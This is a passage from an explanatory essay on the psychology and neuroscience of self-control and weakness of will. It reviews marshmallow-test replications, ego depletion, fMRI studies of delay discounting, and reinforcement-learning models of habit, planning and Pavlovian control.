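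The same sum also produces present bias. If reflection discounts steadily and emotion responds only to immediate pleasure, today's pleasure is weighted by 1 + h and later pleasure is discounted as usual. This is the quasi-hyperbolic formula with β equal to 1/(1 + h). An h of 0.1 gives the β of 0.91 that fitted the food-stamp households. But β is no longer a fixed trait, and should fall when people are hungry or distracted.

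A single chooser with shifting weights would behave identically, as in Fudenberg and Levine's model, but the formula also lists things that should shift the weights. The cake experiment fits the formula, because people with more digits to remember chose cake more often. *A devil on each shoulder* fits less well. In its first study, a mental task weakened the self-control of smokers who had just smoked, as the formula predicts, but strengthened that of smokers who were craving. In its second, hungry dieters chose worse snacks when they had time to deliberate than when they had to choose at once. So thinking does not always work against temptation, perhaps because a craving itself takes up thought and a busy mind has less room for it.

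### What does waiting for a marshmallow predict?

The marshmallow studies became famous for a different result. In 1990 Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Philip Peake reported that children who had waited longer scored higher on the SAT, the American college entrance test, more than a decade later. The correlations were 0.42 for the verbal part and 0.57 for the mathematical part, but they came from only 35 children, all from a nursery school at Stanford University.

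Tyler Watts, Greg Duncan and Haonan Quan repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (2018) with about 900 children from a large American study, concentrating on those whose mothers had no college degree. Each extra minute a child waited at four and a half was associated with achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. This link was about half as strong as the original, and it shrank by two thirds when the researchers controlled for family background, home environment and early ability. Most of the link came from the difference between children who could wait 20 seconds and those who could not. Waiting had little connection with behaviour problems at 15.

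In a 2024 study, Jessica Sperber, Deborah Lowe Vandell, Duncan and Watts followed 702 of these children to the age of 26. Those who had waited longer had slightly more education and a slightly lower body mass index (both correlations were 0.17 in size), but these associations almost disappeared after similar adjustments. Adjusting for early ability may remove part of self-control itself, since a child may wait well because she thinks well. Even so, that possibility would not support the idea that a short marshmallow test measures a lifelong balance between two systems.

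These results don't undermine the effect of covering the treat, because that effect comes from comparing similar children in different situations. They also fit other evidence that waiting depends on the situation. In a 2013 experiment by Celeste Kidd, Holly Palmeri and Richard Aslin, children waited about 12 minutes if the experimenter had already kept a promise about art supplies, and about 3 minutes if she had broken it. A child who doubts that the second marshmallow is coming has a good reason to eat the first, so her choice can be explained without a hot system.

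### Does self-control run out?

Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed in 1998 that self-control draws on a limited supply. They sat hungry students in front of fresh chocolate biscuits and radishes, and told some to eat only the radishes. Those students later gave up on an unsolvable puzzle after about 8 minutes, compared with about 19 for students who had been allowed the biscuits. Baumeister called this effect ego depletion. A 2010 review of nearly 200 such experiments found a substantial average effect, but journals were more likely to publish experiments that found an effect, and later reviews that corrected for this found a much smaller one.

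The direct tests were worse for the theory. In 2016 a team led by Martin Hagger and Nikos Chatzisarantis ran one procedure in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 people and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs objected that the first task hadn't required anyone to break a habit, so it hadn't used up any self-control. Vohs then led a test in 36 laboratories with 3,531 people, using procedures that she and other specialists thought suitable. The 2021 result was an effect of 0.06, again not significant. When the analysis included people whom the plan had excluded, the effect rose to 0.08 and was significant.

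Another project in 2021, led by Junhua Dang in 12 laboratories, did find a small effect, of about a tenth of a standard deviation. Baumeister and his colleagues now say that people who have exerted themselves conserve their remaining energy, much as a runner slows down well before collapsing. That may be true, and long or severe exertion may have a larger effect than ten minutes in a laboratory. But an effect this small cannot support the claims theorists have based on it, including the argument that self-control costs rise steeply. The hot/cool model assumes that stress and distraction affect self-control, which doesn't require self-control to run on a fuel.

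### People with good self-control seldom struggle

If self-control is a contest between two systems, people with a lot of it should win the most contests. Wilhelm Hofmann, Baumeister, Vohs and Georg Förster looked for these contests in ordinary life in *Everyday Temptations* (2012). For a week, 205 adults in Germany carried devices that prompted them several times a day to report any desire they were having, whether it conflicted with another goal, whether they tried to resist it and whether they acted on it.

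Participants reported 7,827 desires, most often for food, drink and sleep. A little under half conflicted with another goal to some degree. People acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they did not resist and about 17 per cent of those they did resist. These are self-reports, and someone who gave in may not remember trying very hard. Still, conflict between desires and goals is clearly a normal part of the day.

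Surprisingly, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring trait self-control, or how self-disciplined a person generally is, reported less conflict between their desires and goals and resisted their desires less often. In 2017 Marina Milyavskaya and Michael Inzlicht similarly found that students who met fewer temptations made more progress towards their goals over the term, while those who put more effort into resisting made no more progress than others.

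Trait self-control is associated with better health, earnings and grades. But Inzlicht and Brent Roberts argue in *The Fable of State Self-Control* (2024) that momentary acts of resistance are not the reason, since disciplined people perform fewer of them and training people to resist has brought no reliable lasting benefit. Much of the evidence is correlational, so it can't show that resisting is useless to someone with a bottle in front of her. It does suggest that the people who drink least may be those who dislike the taste, keep no wine at home or go to bed early.

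### Are there only two systems?

The hot system is described as fast, emotional, simple and reflexive, and the cool system as slow, neutral, complex and reflective. In *The Mythical Number Two* (2018), David Melnikoff and John Bargh dispute the assumption that such features occur together. A process can be intentional or not, conscious or not, controllable or not, and more or less demanding of attention. They find little evidence that these four features divide processes into two types, and many cases in which one process has features of both. For example, someone who tops up a guest's glass in mid-conversation does it intentionally but with almost no attention. If any combination is possible, calling a process "hot" because it is quick doesn't tell us that it is also emotional or hard to control.

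Ainslie accepts that arousal plays a part in some lapses but denies that it can account for all of them. People can reverse their preference between two sums of money that are both at least a year away, when neither is close enough to arouse them, and they can put off a dull task without feeling any appetite. He also questions the cool system. Even four-month-old infants show the basic process by which reward selects behaviour, and he thinks people are born discounting future rewards steeply and have to learn patience. A theory that starts with a patient system therefore assumes what it should explain. In *Hyperbolic discounting versus conditioning and framing*, he suggests that appetite is itself a process that seeks reward, which would make it one more competitor in his marketplace.

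Loewenstein's partial answer is that merely expecting an imminent reward can arouse an appetite, even without the smell or sight of it. This applies to the juice and the snacks, but not to cheques that are a year away.

### Which parts survive

The best-supported part of the hot/cool account is that bodily states and vivid cues change what people choose, and that people allow for this poorly when they plan. The evidence includes choices about real snacks as well as hypothetical money. There is also good experimental evidence that attention affects how long people wait, although most of the classic experiments were small. Conflict between a desire and a goal is common in daily life, so a theory without it would be incomplete.

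The claim that there are exactly two systems has much weaker support. Smokers with cravings controlled themselves better when they had less mental capacity to spare, and hot thoughts about pretzels helped children to wait. Metcalfe and Mischel called the systems a metaphor and did not commit to where in the brain they might be. Evidence has largely failed to support the idea that a few minutes' effort can drain a reserve of willpower.

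The surviving evidence is mixed on whether a person is a coalition. The weights on Ruth's motives shift with hunger, smell and distraction, which would not happen if she had a fixed ranking of wine against clear mornings. But hunger cannot plan or bargain, and it ends once she has eaten, so these shifts alone don't show that she has lasting parts with goals of their own.

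## Do brain scans show rival valuers or one common value?

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen reported finding two systems in brain scans, whereas the hot/cool account had not placed its two systems in the brain. They proposed that the extra weight on the present in the quasi-hyperbolic formula, β, comes from the limbic system, a set of structures involved in emotion and reward. Steady discounting, δ, would come from the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes, and regions connected to it. Fudenberg and Levine cite the study in support of their dual-self model, and it has shaped much of the brain research on addiction.

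### The grasshopper and the ant

The 14 participants chose between pairs of rewards worth $5 to $40, with the larger reward due at least two weeks after the smaller. The smaller reward came at the end of the session in some pairs and two weeks or a month later in others. Participants received the reward they chose in one of the pairs, and according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Now or later fMRI shows why*, the rewards were gift certificates. As they chose, functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recorded changes in blood oxygen, a rough measure of activity in each brain region.

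Three limbic areas were more active when one of the rewards was available that day. These were the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, and the posterior cingulate cortex, further back. Lateral prefrontal and parietal regions were active in every choice, whatever the delay. In choices that included an immediate reward, these lateral regions were more active than the limbic ones when people chose to wait, and about equally active when people took the money at once. McClure's team concluded that limbic and prefrontal systems compete within each of us, and compared them to the grasshopper and the ant in Aesop's fable.

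The evidence for a separate patient valuer was always weak. Visual and motor areas were also active in every choice, so the team kept only the regions that were more active when a choice was difficult. But a region that only held the two sums in memory, or did the arithmetic, would pass that test without valuing anything.

### How one valuer could look like two

The evidence for a separate impatient valuer, the "grasshopper", has a simpler explanation. Suppose the brain has a single valuer that discounts hyperbolically, and that activity in the striatum rises with the value of the best option on offer. The same amount of money is worth more today than later, so the striatum will be more active whenever one of the options is immediate.

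McClure's team foresaw this objection. They estimated the value of the better option in each pair, removed its effect statistically and found the same pattern. However, their estimate assumed a steady discount rate, which they put at 7.5 per cent a week. The table shows why this assumption matters. For a choice between $20 and $25 two weeks later, it compares the better option's present value for a hyperbolic discounter, with k at 0.02 per day, to its value at a steady rate.

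| The $20 is due | Hyperbolic value | Value at a steady 7.5% a week |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 20.0 | 21.6 |
| In two weeks | 16.0 | 18.7 |
| In four weeks | 13.6 | 16.2 |

For the hyperbolic discounter, the better option loses 4.0 in value over the first two weeks of delay and 2.4 over the next two, while the steady rate predicts losses of 2.9 and 2.5. Correcting for value with the steady rate therefore removes too little of the gap between today and two weeks from now, and what remains looks like a special response to immediate money. The 2004 result may not have arisen this way, but the correction could not rule it out.

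In 2007 Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the idea more directly. Their ten participants chose between a fixed sum at once and another sum whose size and delay changed from trial to trial. Kable and Glimcher used each person's choices to work out their discount curve, then looked for brain regions where activity rose and fell with the discounted value of the delayed sum. They found this pattern in the ventral striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate, which the 2004 study had assigned to the impatient system.

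The immediate sum in Kable and Glimcher's experiment never changed, so a region that tracked the value of immediate money alone should have responded the same way on every trial. A region that tracks value in general would produce both their result and the higher activity for immediate rewards found in 2004.

McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time Discounting for Primary Rewards*, extended the earlier finding to thirsty people choosing between small amounts of juice or water, with delays of minutes. Juice is a better test of temptation than a gift certificate, but the result is still ambiguous because a single valuer would also value juice now more than juice in ten minutes.

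### Eighty studies together

Samples of 10 and 14 people are very small. Lakhani, Souther and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of neural systems underlying delay discounting*, combined 80 fMRI studies of choices about delayed money, with 3,235 participants in total. For each point in the brain, they calculated how many studies had reported a peak of activity within 10 millimetres.

Of the 24 analyses that tested for activity tracking discounted value, 15 had a peak near the same point in the striatum, and there were further clusters in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. The lateral prefrontal regions responded to doing the task itself, and some other frontal regions responded to difficult choices.

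If an impatient valuer and a patient one were competing, we would expect the striatum to be more active when people take the early reward, and the lateral prefrontal cortex to be more active when they wait. Lakhani and colleagues found neither. The main cluster for patient choices was in the motor cortex, and most of the studies behind it had told people to choose the later reward with their middle finger and the earlier one with their index finger. Twenty studies had found no extra activity for impulsive choices and 15 had found none for patient choices, but only two had failed to find activity that tracked value.

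Kable co-wrote the analysis, so it is not a neutral judgment of his own dispute. Still, the team registered its plan in advance, and a second statistical method gave largely the same answer. The more serious limitation is that the analysis records where peaks in brain activity occur but not how large they are, so it could miss a weak but real difference between patient and impulsive choices. It also covers only money, and includes only nine analyses that compared choices with and without an immediate reward. Those nine agreed on a cluster in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, but a single valuer would produce that too.

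### What dieters' brains respond to

A common value signal would still need a way to include future consequences. Hare, Camerer and Rangel (2009), in *Self-Control in Decision-Making Involves Modulation of the vmPFC Valuation System*, looked for one in 37 people who said they were dieting. In the scanner, each dieter rated 50 foods for taste and, separately, for health. The experimenters then picked a food that the dieter had rated neutral on both. The dieter chose between that food and each of the others, knowing that one choice would be carried out.

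The researchers called 19 of the dieters self-controllers because they turned down most of the foods they liked but considered unhealthy. The other 18 chose by taste alone. In both groups, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much the person wanted the food, as measured by the strength of the choice. This activity reflected both health and taste ratings in the self-controllers, but only taste ratings in the others.

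If a region tracks what people decide, and we sort people by whether their decisions reflect health, we should expect the region's activity to reflect health in only one group. The result supports a common value signal, but it doesn't show how health comes to affect that signal.

Hare and colleagues found that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the lateral area, was more active when dieters in either group resisted a tempting food than when they gave in. Among the self-controllers, those with more activity there had a weaker ventromedial response to the tempting foods they refused. Dorsolateral activity did not follow the health ratings, so the researchers concluded that the region adjusts the common value rather than holding a rival one. The evidence is weakest on how the two regions connect, because they found no direct link and then proposed an indirect one through a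 third region. That route is plausible but needs an independent test.

The dieters who chose by taste had rated the same foods as unhealthy shortly before, but that knowledge didn't affect their choices. Some of them may have been akratic, while others may have decided that one snack didn't matter. We can't tell these cases apart from the experiment, because nobody asked the dieters which food they thought it would be better to eat.

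### Disrupting the prefrontal cortex

A scan can show that a region is active during self-control, but not that self-control depends on it. In *Lateral prefrontal cortex and self-control in intertemporal choice*, Figner, Knoch and colleagues (2010) used repeated magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the lateral prefrontal cortex. Participants received pulses on the left side, pulses on the right side or a sham treatment. They then answered questions such as whether they would prefer $20 today or $30 in two weeks, an example from Live Science's *Seat of Temptation Found in the Brain*.

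People who received pulses on the left chose the immediate reward more often than the other two groups. When both rewards lay in the future, the groups chose alike. The pulses also did not change how people valued immediate and delayed rewards when asked directly.

This result comes closer to akrasia than anything in the scanning studies, because people's choices became more impulsive while their valuations stayed the same. It also fits poorly with the idea that the lateral prefrontal cortex works by adjusting value. If the pulses had lowered the value of future rewards, people should have rated those rewards lower and become less patient when choosing between two delayed sums. Neither happened, and Figner and colleagues concluded that the region provides a separate mechanism of self-control. But rating rewards may be a different task from choosing between them, since a person can like $30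 as much as ever and still give it less weight when $20 is available now.

Immediate rewards may attract more attention, which would explain why the pulses mattered only when one reward was immediate. Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula*, recorded electrical activity in the brains of 24 people choosing between sums of money. An immediate option made people more impulsive and produced a larger response at an early stage of visual processing. If immediate rewards do attract more attention, resisting them may require help from the prefrontal cortex even though the brain values all rewards in one place.

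### Self-control as one choice with many inputs

In 2017 the psychologist Elliot Berkman and his colleagues proposed that self-control is an ordinary choice between options of different value. On their account, a person gives each option a value by combining everything that counts for or against it, such as taste, health, effort and what friends will think. This takes time, and she acts once one option's value is clearly highest. She shows self-control if that option serves her long-term goal.

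Suppose the taste of the wine counts 6 for Ruth and her friend's company 2, while a bad night's sleep counts −5 and breaking her word −2. The total is 1, against 0 for leaving the wine, so she drinks. If her friend mentions the early meeting, and the bad night's sleep now counts −7.5, the total falls to −1.5 and she leaves the wine. The taste still counts 6, so nothing has suppressed the wine's appeal.

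On this account, a choice feels like a struggle when the options are close in value. Participants in the 2004 study took an average of 3.95 seconds over difficult choices and 3.42 over easy ones, as we would expect if closely matched options take longer to tell apart. The account also seems to narrow the disagreement over two systems, because the formula of Bhatia, O'Donoghue and Loewenstein already adds an emotional pull to a reflective value in a single sum. The remaining disagreement is over whether the inputs should be grouped into two systems, and there is little support for that in the scans.

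If we infer an option's value only from the person's choice, the account is circular and can explain any choice. Brain activity offers a partly independent measure of value, and so do experiments that change one input and predict the effect on choice.

Kapetaniou and Soutschek (2025), in *Beyond impulse control*, develop a version in which the prefrontal cortex builds up the value of distant rewards instead of holding back impulses. They point out that patience is linked to good working memory but has little relation to how well people suppress automatic responses in tests. People also become more patient when experimenters tie the date of a reward to a specific event in their future, which should make the reward easier to imagine. On this view, Ruth resists the wine better by picturing the morning than by telling herself no. But the account doesn't yet explain why disrupting the region didn't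 change the valuations that Figner and colleagues collected.

A recent trial seems to support it. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating task-outcome value to mitigate real-world procrastination via noninvasive brain stimulation*, gave 46 chronic procrastinators seven sessions of either a weak current over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex or a sham treatment. Each time, participants named a real task they had to do the next day. At the start, 16 of the 23 people in each group put off their task. At the end, nobody in the treated group did, compared with 13 in the sham group. Six months later, 9 of 22 people in the treated group and 17 of 23 in the sham group put off their task.

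Participants procrastinated less if they came to value the results of their tasks more, but finding the tasks less unpleasant made no clear difference. That fits the idea that the region builds value. But a fall from 16 procrastinators to none is suspiciously large, and Chen and colleagues warn that small samples can exaggerate effects. They also describe their analysis of value's role as exploratory, because they measured value and did not manipulate it.

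Other recent results are less encouraging. In *Effects on impulsivity and delay discounting of intermittent theta burst stimulation* (2025), a small trial with patients who had borderline personality disorder, adding magnetic stimulation to therapy did not change how steeply the patients discounted delayed money. Marson and Cona (2026) stimulated the brain with alternating current in *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*. They list steeper discounting among their main findings but state in the full title that the stimulation had no effect on discounting, so the study doesn't clearly support either side.

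### What a common value leaves open

The evidence for a common value signal makes the grasshopper and the ant an unlikely model of the brain, at least if it means that one system values only the present and another values the future. It is much weaker evidence against inner competition. Ruth can't both pour the wine and leave it, so her brain has to turn all her motives into one action, however badly they conflict. We should therefore expect a common signal near the point where her brain selects an action, whether she is a unified maximiser or a coalition of competing motives. Similarly, a parliamentary vote produces a single result whether the members agreed or struck a deal.

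The scanner may also be too coarse to detect some conflicts. Each measurement averages over many thousands of neurons, so two groups of neurons with opposite preferences in the same region could look like one signal.

Whether the person is a coalition depends on what happens before the inputs are combined. Health counted for more in some dieters' choices than in others', but each dieter could still have a fixed ranking of foods. The magnetic pulses changed how people chose, but a unified maximiser might also choose differently if its brain were disrupted from outside. Evidence for lasting parts would be an input that acts to keep its influence, such as a concern for health that leads a dieter to avoid the bakery tomorrow. These experiments measured only single choices between foods or sums of money, so they could not detect this.

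## How do several learning systems in one brain produce akrasia?

Ruth's motives may feed into a common value signal, but a brain scan doesn't explain how each motive came to influence her as it does. Computational neuroscientists look for the explanation in learning. They distinguish at least three controllers, or ways of using past experience to choose an action, which can favour different actions in the same situation. If this is right, someone can have an inner conflict even when all her controllers work towards the same rewards.

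### Planning, habit and approach

Model-based control is planning. The learner builds a model of which action leads to which situation and what each outcome is worth, then chooses by searching forward through it, as a chess player works through possible moves. Ruth plans this way if she reasons that wine at eight leads to a bad night, and a bad night to a poor meeting. If her boss cancels the meeting, the value she puts on the wine changes at once.

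Model-free control is habit. For each action in each situation, the learner stores one number, which estimates the reward that will follow. It adjusts the number after each attempt, like the learner in the earlier example that came to prefer clear mornings. If the reward comes only after several actions, each estimate moves towards the stored value of the next situation, so the effect of a reward spreads back one step at a time. Looking up a number takes almost no effort. But the number doesn't record what the reward was, so if the reward becomes worthless, the number stays the same until the learner acts again and gets less than it expected.

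In Pavlovian control, an animal learns that a cue predicts something good or bad, but its response to the cue is innate. Animals approach cues that predict food, and they withdraw or freeze when a cue predicts harm. If the sight of a bottle predicts wine, it draws Ruth towards the bottle, whatever the consequences of drinking.

Psychologists separate planning from habit by changing how much an animal wants a reward. In the standard experiment, hungry rats learn to press a lever and then fetch a food pellet from a tray. The experimenters then make the pellets less appealing, either by letting the rats eat their fill or by pairing the pellets with illness. They give the rats the lever again but deliver no food, so the rats can't learn anything new by pressing. After moderate training, rats press much less once the food is less appealing, so they must have been pressing to get that food. After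 long training, they press about as often as rats that still find the food appealing. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe a companion test that breaks the link between the lever and the food. An animal that presses to get the food should then stop.

Brain damage can remove either kind of control and leave the other intact. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn the task fairly normally but never form the habit, even after long training. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the prefrontal cortex, keep pressing for food they no longer want, even after only moderate training.

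### When habit takes over from planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that when the brain's two controllers disagree, it relies on whichever is more certain. In their model, each controller estimates how likely an action is to lead to reward, along with a variance, which measures how far wrong the estimate might be. The brain uses the estimate with the smaller variance, even if the other estimate is higher.

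The two controllers' estimates are uncertain for different reasons. Planning makes better use of each experience, because one new fact about the food changes the value of every action that leads to it, but each step of the search adds some error. Habit reads a stored value, which adds almost no error, but that value needs many trials to become reliable. So planning's estimates are usually more certain early in training, and habit's are more certain later.

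The simulated learner behaved like the rats, including in two exceptions to the rule that long training produces habits. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods stay sensitive to whether a food has been spoiled. In the model, this happens because their experience is split between the two actions. Going to the food tray also stays sensitive, because it is only one step from the food and so requires little search. The evidence for this second exception is weaker, since the difference was significant only when the experimenters pooled several groups of rats.

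Suppose Ruth has drunk wine at eight on hundreds of evenings, and her habit system gives a glass a value of 4, with a variance of 1. Her planning system accounts for tomorrow's unusual early meeting and gives the glass a value of −2, but with a variance of 3, because she has to guess how she will sleep and how the meeting will go. The habit system's estimate has the smaller variance, so it controls her choice and she drinks. That estimate is precise but wrong, because none of her past evenings came before a meeting like this one.

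This conflict differs from the struggle between an impulsive system and a rational one. According to Daw and colleagues, both controllers pursue "identical rational ends", and relying on habit is often the better way to achieve them.

### The pigeon that pecks away its dinner

Pavlovian responses can override both planning and habit. If a key lights up just before food arrives, pigeons start to peck the key, although the food comes whether they peck or not. In 1969 David and Harriet Williams withheld the food on any trial in which the bird pecked. The pigeons pecked less but didn't stop, so they lost food they could have had by not pecking.

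Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, built a model of this experiment. The bird learns three quantities from experience: the value of holding back, the value of pecking, and v, the food it expects on an average trial. The lit key also gives it an innate urge to peck, which is as strong as v. A weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much the urge counts against what the bird has learned:

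score for holding back = (1 − ω) × (value of holding back − v)

score for pecking = (1 − ω) × (value of pecking − v) + ω × v

The bird usually takes the action with the higher score, but sometimes takes the other. With enough training, it learns that holding back is worth 1 and pecking is worth 0. The table shows the formula's results for such a bird, with the same setting as the simulations for how strongly the bird favours the higher score.

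| Weight on the innate urge (ω) | Trials on which the bird holds back and gets food |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 38% |

A bird with ω at 0.8 knows exactly what each action is worth, yet it loses most of its food. More practice won't help, because the more often the bird holds back, the more food the lit key predicts and the stronger its urge to peck.

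The model is an illustration that Dayan and his colleagues did not fit to data from particular birds. They suggest that evolution has set ω fairly high because approaching signs of food is nearly always sensible. On this view, what we call the will might be a process that lowers ω when approach does harm.

Several other experiments show animals failing in this way. In a 1986 study by Hershberger, chicks could get food only by running away from it, and they couldn't learn to do so. Wolfgang Köhler placed food on the other side of a bent fence from his dogs. When he released them far from the fence, they ran round it and ate, but when he released them close to it, they ran straight towards the food and couldn't reach it. Being near the food made the dogs act impulsively, much as hyperbolic discounting would predict, but they wanted the same food in both cases.

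Dayan and colleagues conclude from such cases that the Pavlovian system, unlike the emotional system in Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's model, can have the same goals as the other systems. But it has few ways of pursuing them, mostly approach and withdrawal, and it looks short-sighted because the things it approaches are close by. So a person could act against her better judgement without any part of her wanting something different.

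Pavlovian pull may also explain a puzzle about the children in Mischel's experiments. In an online roundtable that Haas organised, the philosopher Nora Heinzelmann points out that a child who waits for the second marshmallow and then gives in can't simply be discounting it, because it gets closer in time as she waits. If seeing the treat in front of her gives her even a 5 per cent chance of reaching for it in any minute, she has a 54 per cent chance of giving in within 15 minutes, even if she never changes her mind about what the second marshmallow is worth.

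Dayan and his colleagues acknowledge that the account can't explain all hyperbolic discounting. People discount hypothetical money in much the same way, even though a hypothetical question gives them nothing to approach. The account also doesn't fit Ruth if she phones round to find a shop that still has wine, because phoning is neither approach nor withdrawal.

### How separate are habit and planning?

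Daw and his colleagues treated the two controllers as strictly separate to keep the model simple. They pointed out that the brain regions involved are closely connected, and that a planner can search a few steps ahead and then use a stored value for the rest. A chess player does something similar when she thinks three moves ahead and judges the resulting position by eye. In a brain that works like this, most choices would mix planning with habit.

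It is also unclear how much human behaviour is habitual in this sense. In the roundtable that Haas organised, the psychologist Agnes Moors argues that the evidence is weak. In animals, drug-seeking habits appear mainly when there is only one action and one reward, and planning soon takes over again once the animals receive the spoiled reward again. People always have other things to do, and those who drink too much keep getting hangovers. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people. A laboratory task that had seemed to show human habits proved unsuitable for detecting them.

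Moors also questions what the test with spoiled food shows. Stressed people may go on eating when they are full, and earlier researchers took this as a sign of habit. But they may be eating to calm themselves, which is still a goal, though not the one the experimenters spoiled. On her account, most weak-willed behaviour is a contest between two goals. For example, a smoker who wants to live longer may smoke because she also wants relief from unbearable stress.

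Moors's explanation is plausible for many smokers, but it is hard to refute, since a theorist can nearly always suggest another goal. It explains the rats less well, because it requires that long training gives them a second reason to press and that damage to the dorsolateral striatum removes that reason. Habit and planning therefore look separable in rats, but the evidence that they are separable in people is much weaker.

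### Many horizons make one hyperbola

Learners within one brain may also differ in how far ahead they look. Suppose two learners have equal influence over a person's choices. Both discount at a constant rate, but a reward loses half its value with each day of delay for one and 5 per cent for the other. The choice is again between 50 on a certain day and 100 three days later. The table gives the value of the 50 and then of the 100.

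| When she chooses | Impatient learner | Patient learner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days before the 50 is due | 0.05 against 0.01 | 29.9 against 51.3 | 15.0 against 25.7 |
| On the day | 50 against 12.5 | 50 against 85.7 | 50 against 49.1 |

The impatient learner favours the 50 on both occasions and the patient one favours the 100, but the ranking based on the average of their valuations changes. Ten days ahead, both rewards are worth almost nothing to the impatient learner, so it has hardly any influence on the average, and the 100 ranks higher. On the day, it has enough influence to put the 50 ahead.

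With a suitable mixture of many learners, the average is exactly the hyperbolic formula. We can write a steady discounter's curve as e^(−rD), where D is the delay and r is the discount rate. Suppose the rates in the population follow an exponential distribution with mean k, so that low rates are common and higher ones increasingly rare. The density of learners at rate r is then (1/k) × e^(−r/k). To find the average value of a reward of 1, we multiply each learner's value by this density and add up over all rates from zero to infinity:

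∫ (1/k) e^(−r/k) × e^(−rD) dr = (1/k) × ∫ e^(−r(D + 1/k)) dr

= (1/k) × 1/(D + 1/k)

= 1/(1 + kD)

The learners' average valuation of the reward falls steeply at short delays because the impatient learners discount it quickly. At longer delays, only the patient learners still value it much, so the curve flattens.

In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009) built a simulated animal on this principle. It had many learners, each with a fixed discount factor drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, which is the distribution above with k equal to 1. The learners voted on each action. When the animal chose between two levers with different rewards and delays, its choices followed hyperbolic discounting, and a few dozen learners were enough for a close match.

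The simulation worked only if the learners kept separate stored values and combined them only when they voted. Suppose a reward comes after a ten-second wait, divided into one-second steps. Under hyperbolic discounting with k at 1 per second, the reward is worth 1/11 of its size, or about 0.09. If the learners share one set of values, their discount factors average out to a half at every step, and the reward is worth about 0.001 of its size. This is ordinary exponential discounting.

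The result depends on the mix of rates. Kurth-Nelson and Redish point out that a population with many very patient and very impatient learners, and few in between, would not produce a hyperbola. This makes the theory testable, because with enough data researchers could tell a sum of exponentials from a true hyperbola. Similarly, psychologists once described forgetting with a hyperbola and later found that a sum of exponentials fitted better.

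Evidence for such a mixture has since come from dopamine neurons. These cells respond when a reward, or a cue that predicts one, is better than expected, and many researchers think they carry the error signal that updates stored values. Two papers in *Nature* in 2025 reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount at different rates. Mice learned that different odours predicted a reward after different delays. As the delay grew, the response to the odour fell steeply in some neurons and gently in others. These delays last seconds, so the finding doesn't show that people's preferences over days or months come from such a mixture. It also doesn't show that the neurons' values are averaged as the model requires.

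*A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* suggests how a circuit could set its own discount rate. It traces the signal from neurons in the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, to the dopamine neurons they influence. The dopamine response has a positive phase and a larger negative one, and the ratio between the two determines the discount factor. If that ratio varied between circuits, their discount rates would too.

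### One learner who is unsure

The same curve can come from a single learner. In 1998 Peter Sozou considered an animal waiting for a reward that might disappear, perhaps because a rival eats it. If the risk of loss is a constant r per day, the chance that the reward survives a delay of D days is e^(−rD). Suppose the animal doesn't know r, and its beliefs about r follow an exponential distribution with mean k. Averaging the chance of survival over these beliefs gives the same integral as before, so the animal should discount by 1/(1 + kD).

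The two explanations make different predictions about someone who chooses twice. Both predict that a person with k at 0.5 will prefer the 100 ten days before the 50 is due. On Sozou's account, if both rewards are still there ten days later, she should conclude that the risk is lower than she feared. Her k falls to 0.083, and the 100 is now worth 80 to her, so she keeps to her plan. If her choices instead come from a set of learners with fixed influence, her k stays at 0.5 and she switches to the 50.

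Sozou's learner would therefore look impatient in a cross-sectional test but consistent in a longitudinal one. This is close to what Read and colleagues found with vouchers. Sozou's account doesn't explain the people who planned to eat fruit and then took chocolate, because nobody doubted that the fruit would still be there.

### Does this remove the puzzle of akrasia?

Haas argues that Davidson's puzzle disappears once we accept that there are three controllers. The puzzle relies on the principle that a person who judges A better than B will do A if she freely tries to do either. Haas limits the principle to whichever controller is in charge, so that the person will try to do A if that controller values A above B. Haas assumes that conscious judgement comes from the planning controller, so when the habitual or Pavlovian controller is in charge, a person can judge one act better and do the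 other without contradiction.

Julia Haas describes two kinds of weakness. In the habitual kind, planning identifies the better act, but habit gets control because it has the better record in familiar situations. She uses this to explain Davidson's example of a tired man who gets out of bed to brush his teeth, although he judges it better to stay there. *An empirical solution to the puzzle of weakness of will* (2018) adds that he needn't feel compelled, because the habit is his own way of valuing things. He would also soon learn from the lost sleep and stop getting up.

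The explanation fits the toothbrusher less well than it seems. A stored value belongs to a particular situation, and he normally brushes his teeth before getting into bed, not after lying there thinking it over. The explanation also predicts that he would soon stop, which is a problem in Ruth's case because many drinkers regret the same kind of evening for years. Haas could answer that the next morning hardly affects a habit with a short time horizon, but that answer relies on discounting again.

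The other kind of weakness involves pruning. When people plan, they may abandon a branch of possibilities as soon as it starts badly, without working out where it leads. Haas thinks a strong attraction can have a similar effect. In Austin's college dinner example, the sight of the ice cream cuts off the branch in which the man doesn't take it, and he eats calmly because he is no longer considering any alternative.

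Haas cites a 2012 experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues that showed pruning for large losses, so extending pruning to attractive desserts is a guess. Also, if the man's planning no longer includes leaving the ice cream, it can't produce the judgement that leaving it would be better. Haas replies in a footnote that the options a person is conscious of may not match those in his decision systems. But her solution assumes that conscious judgement comes from one of those systems.

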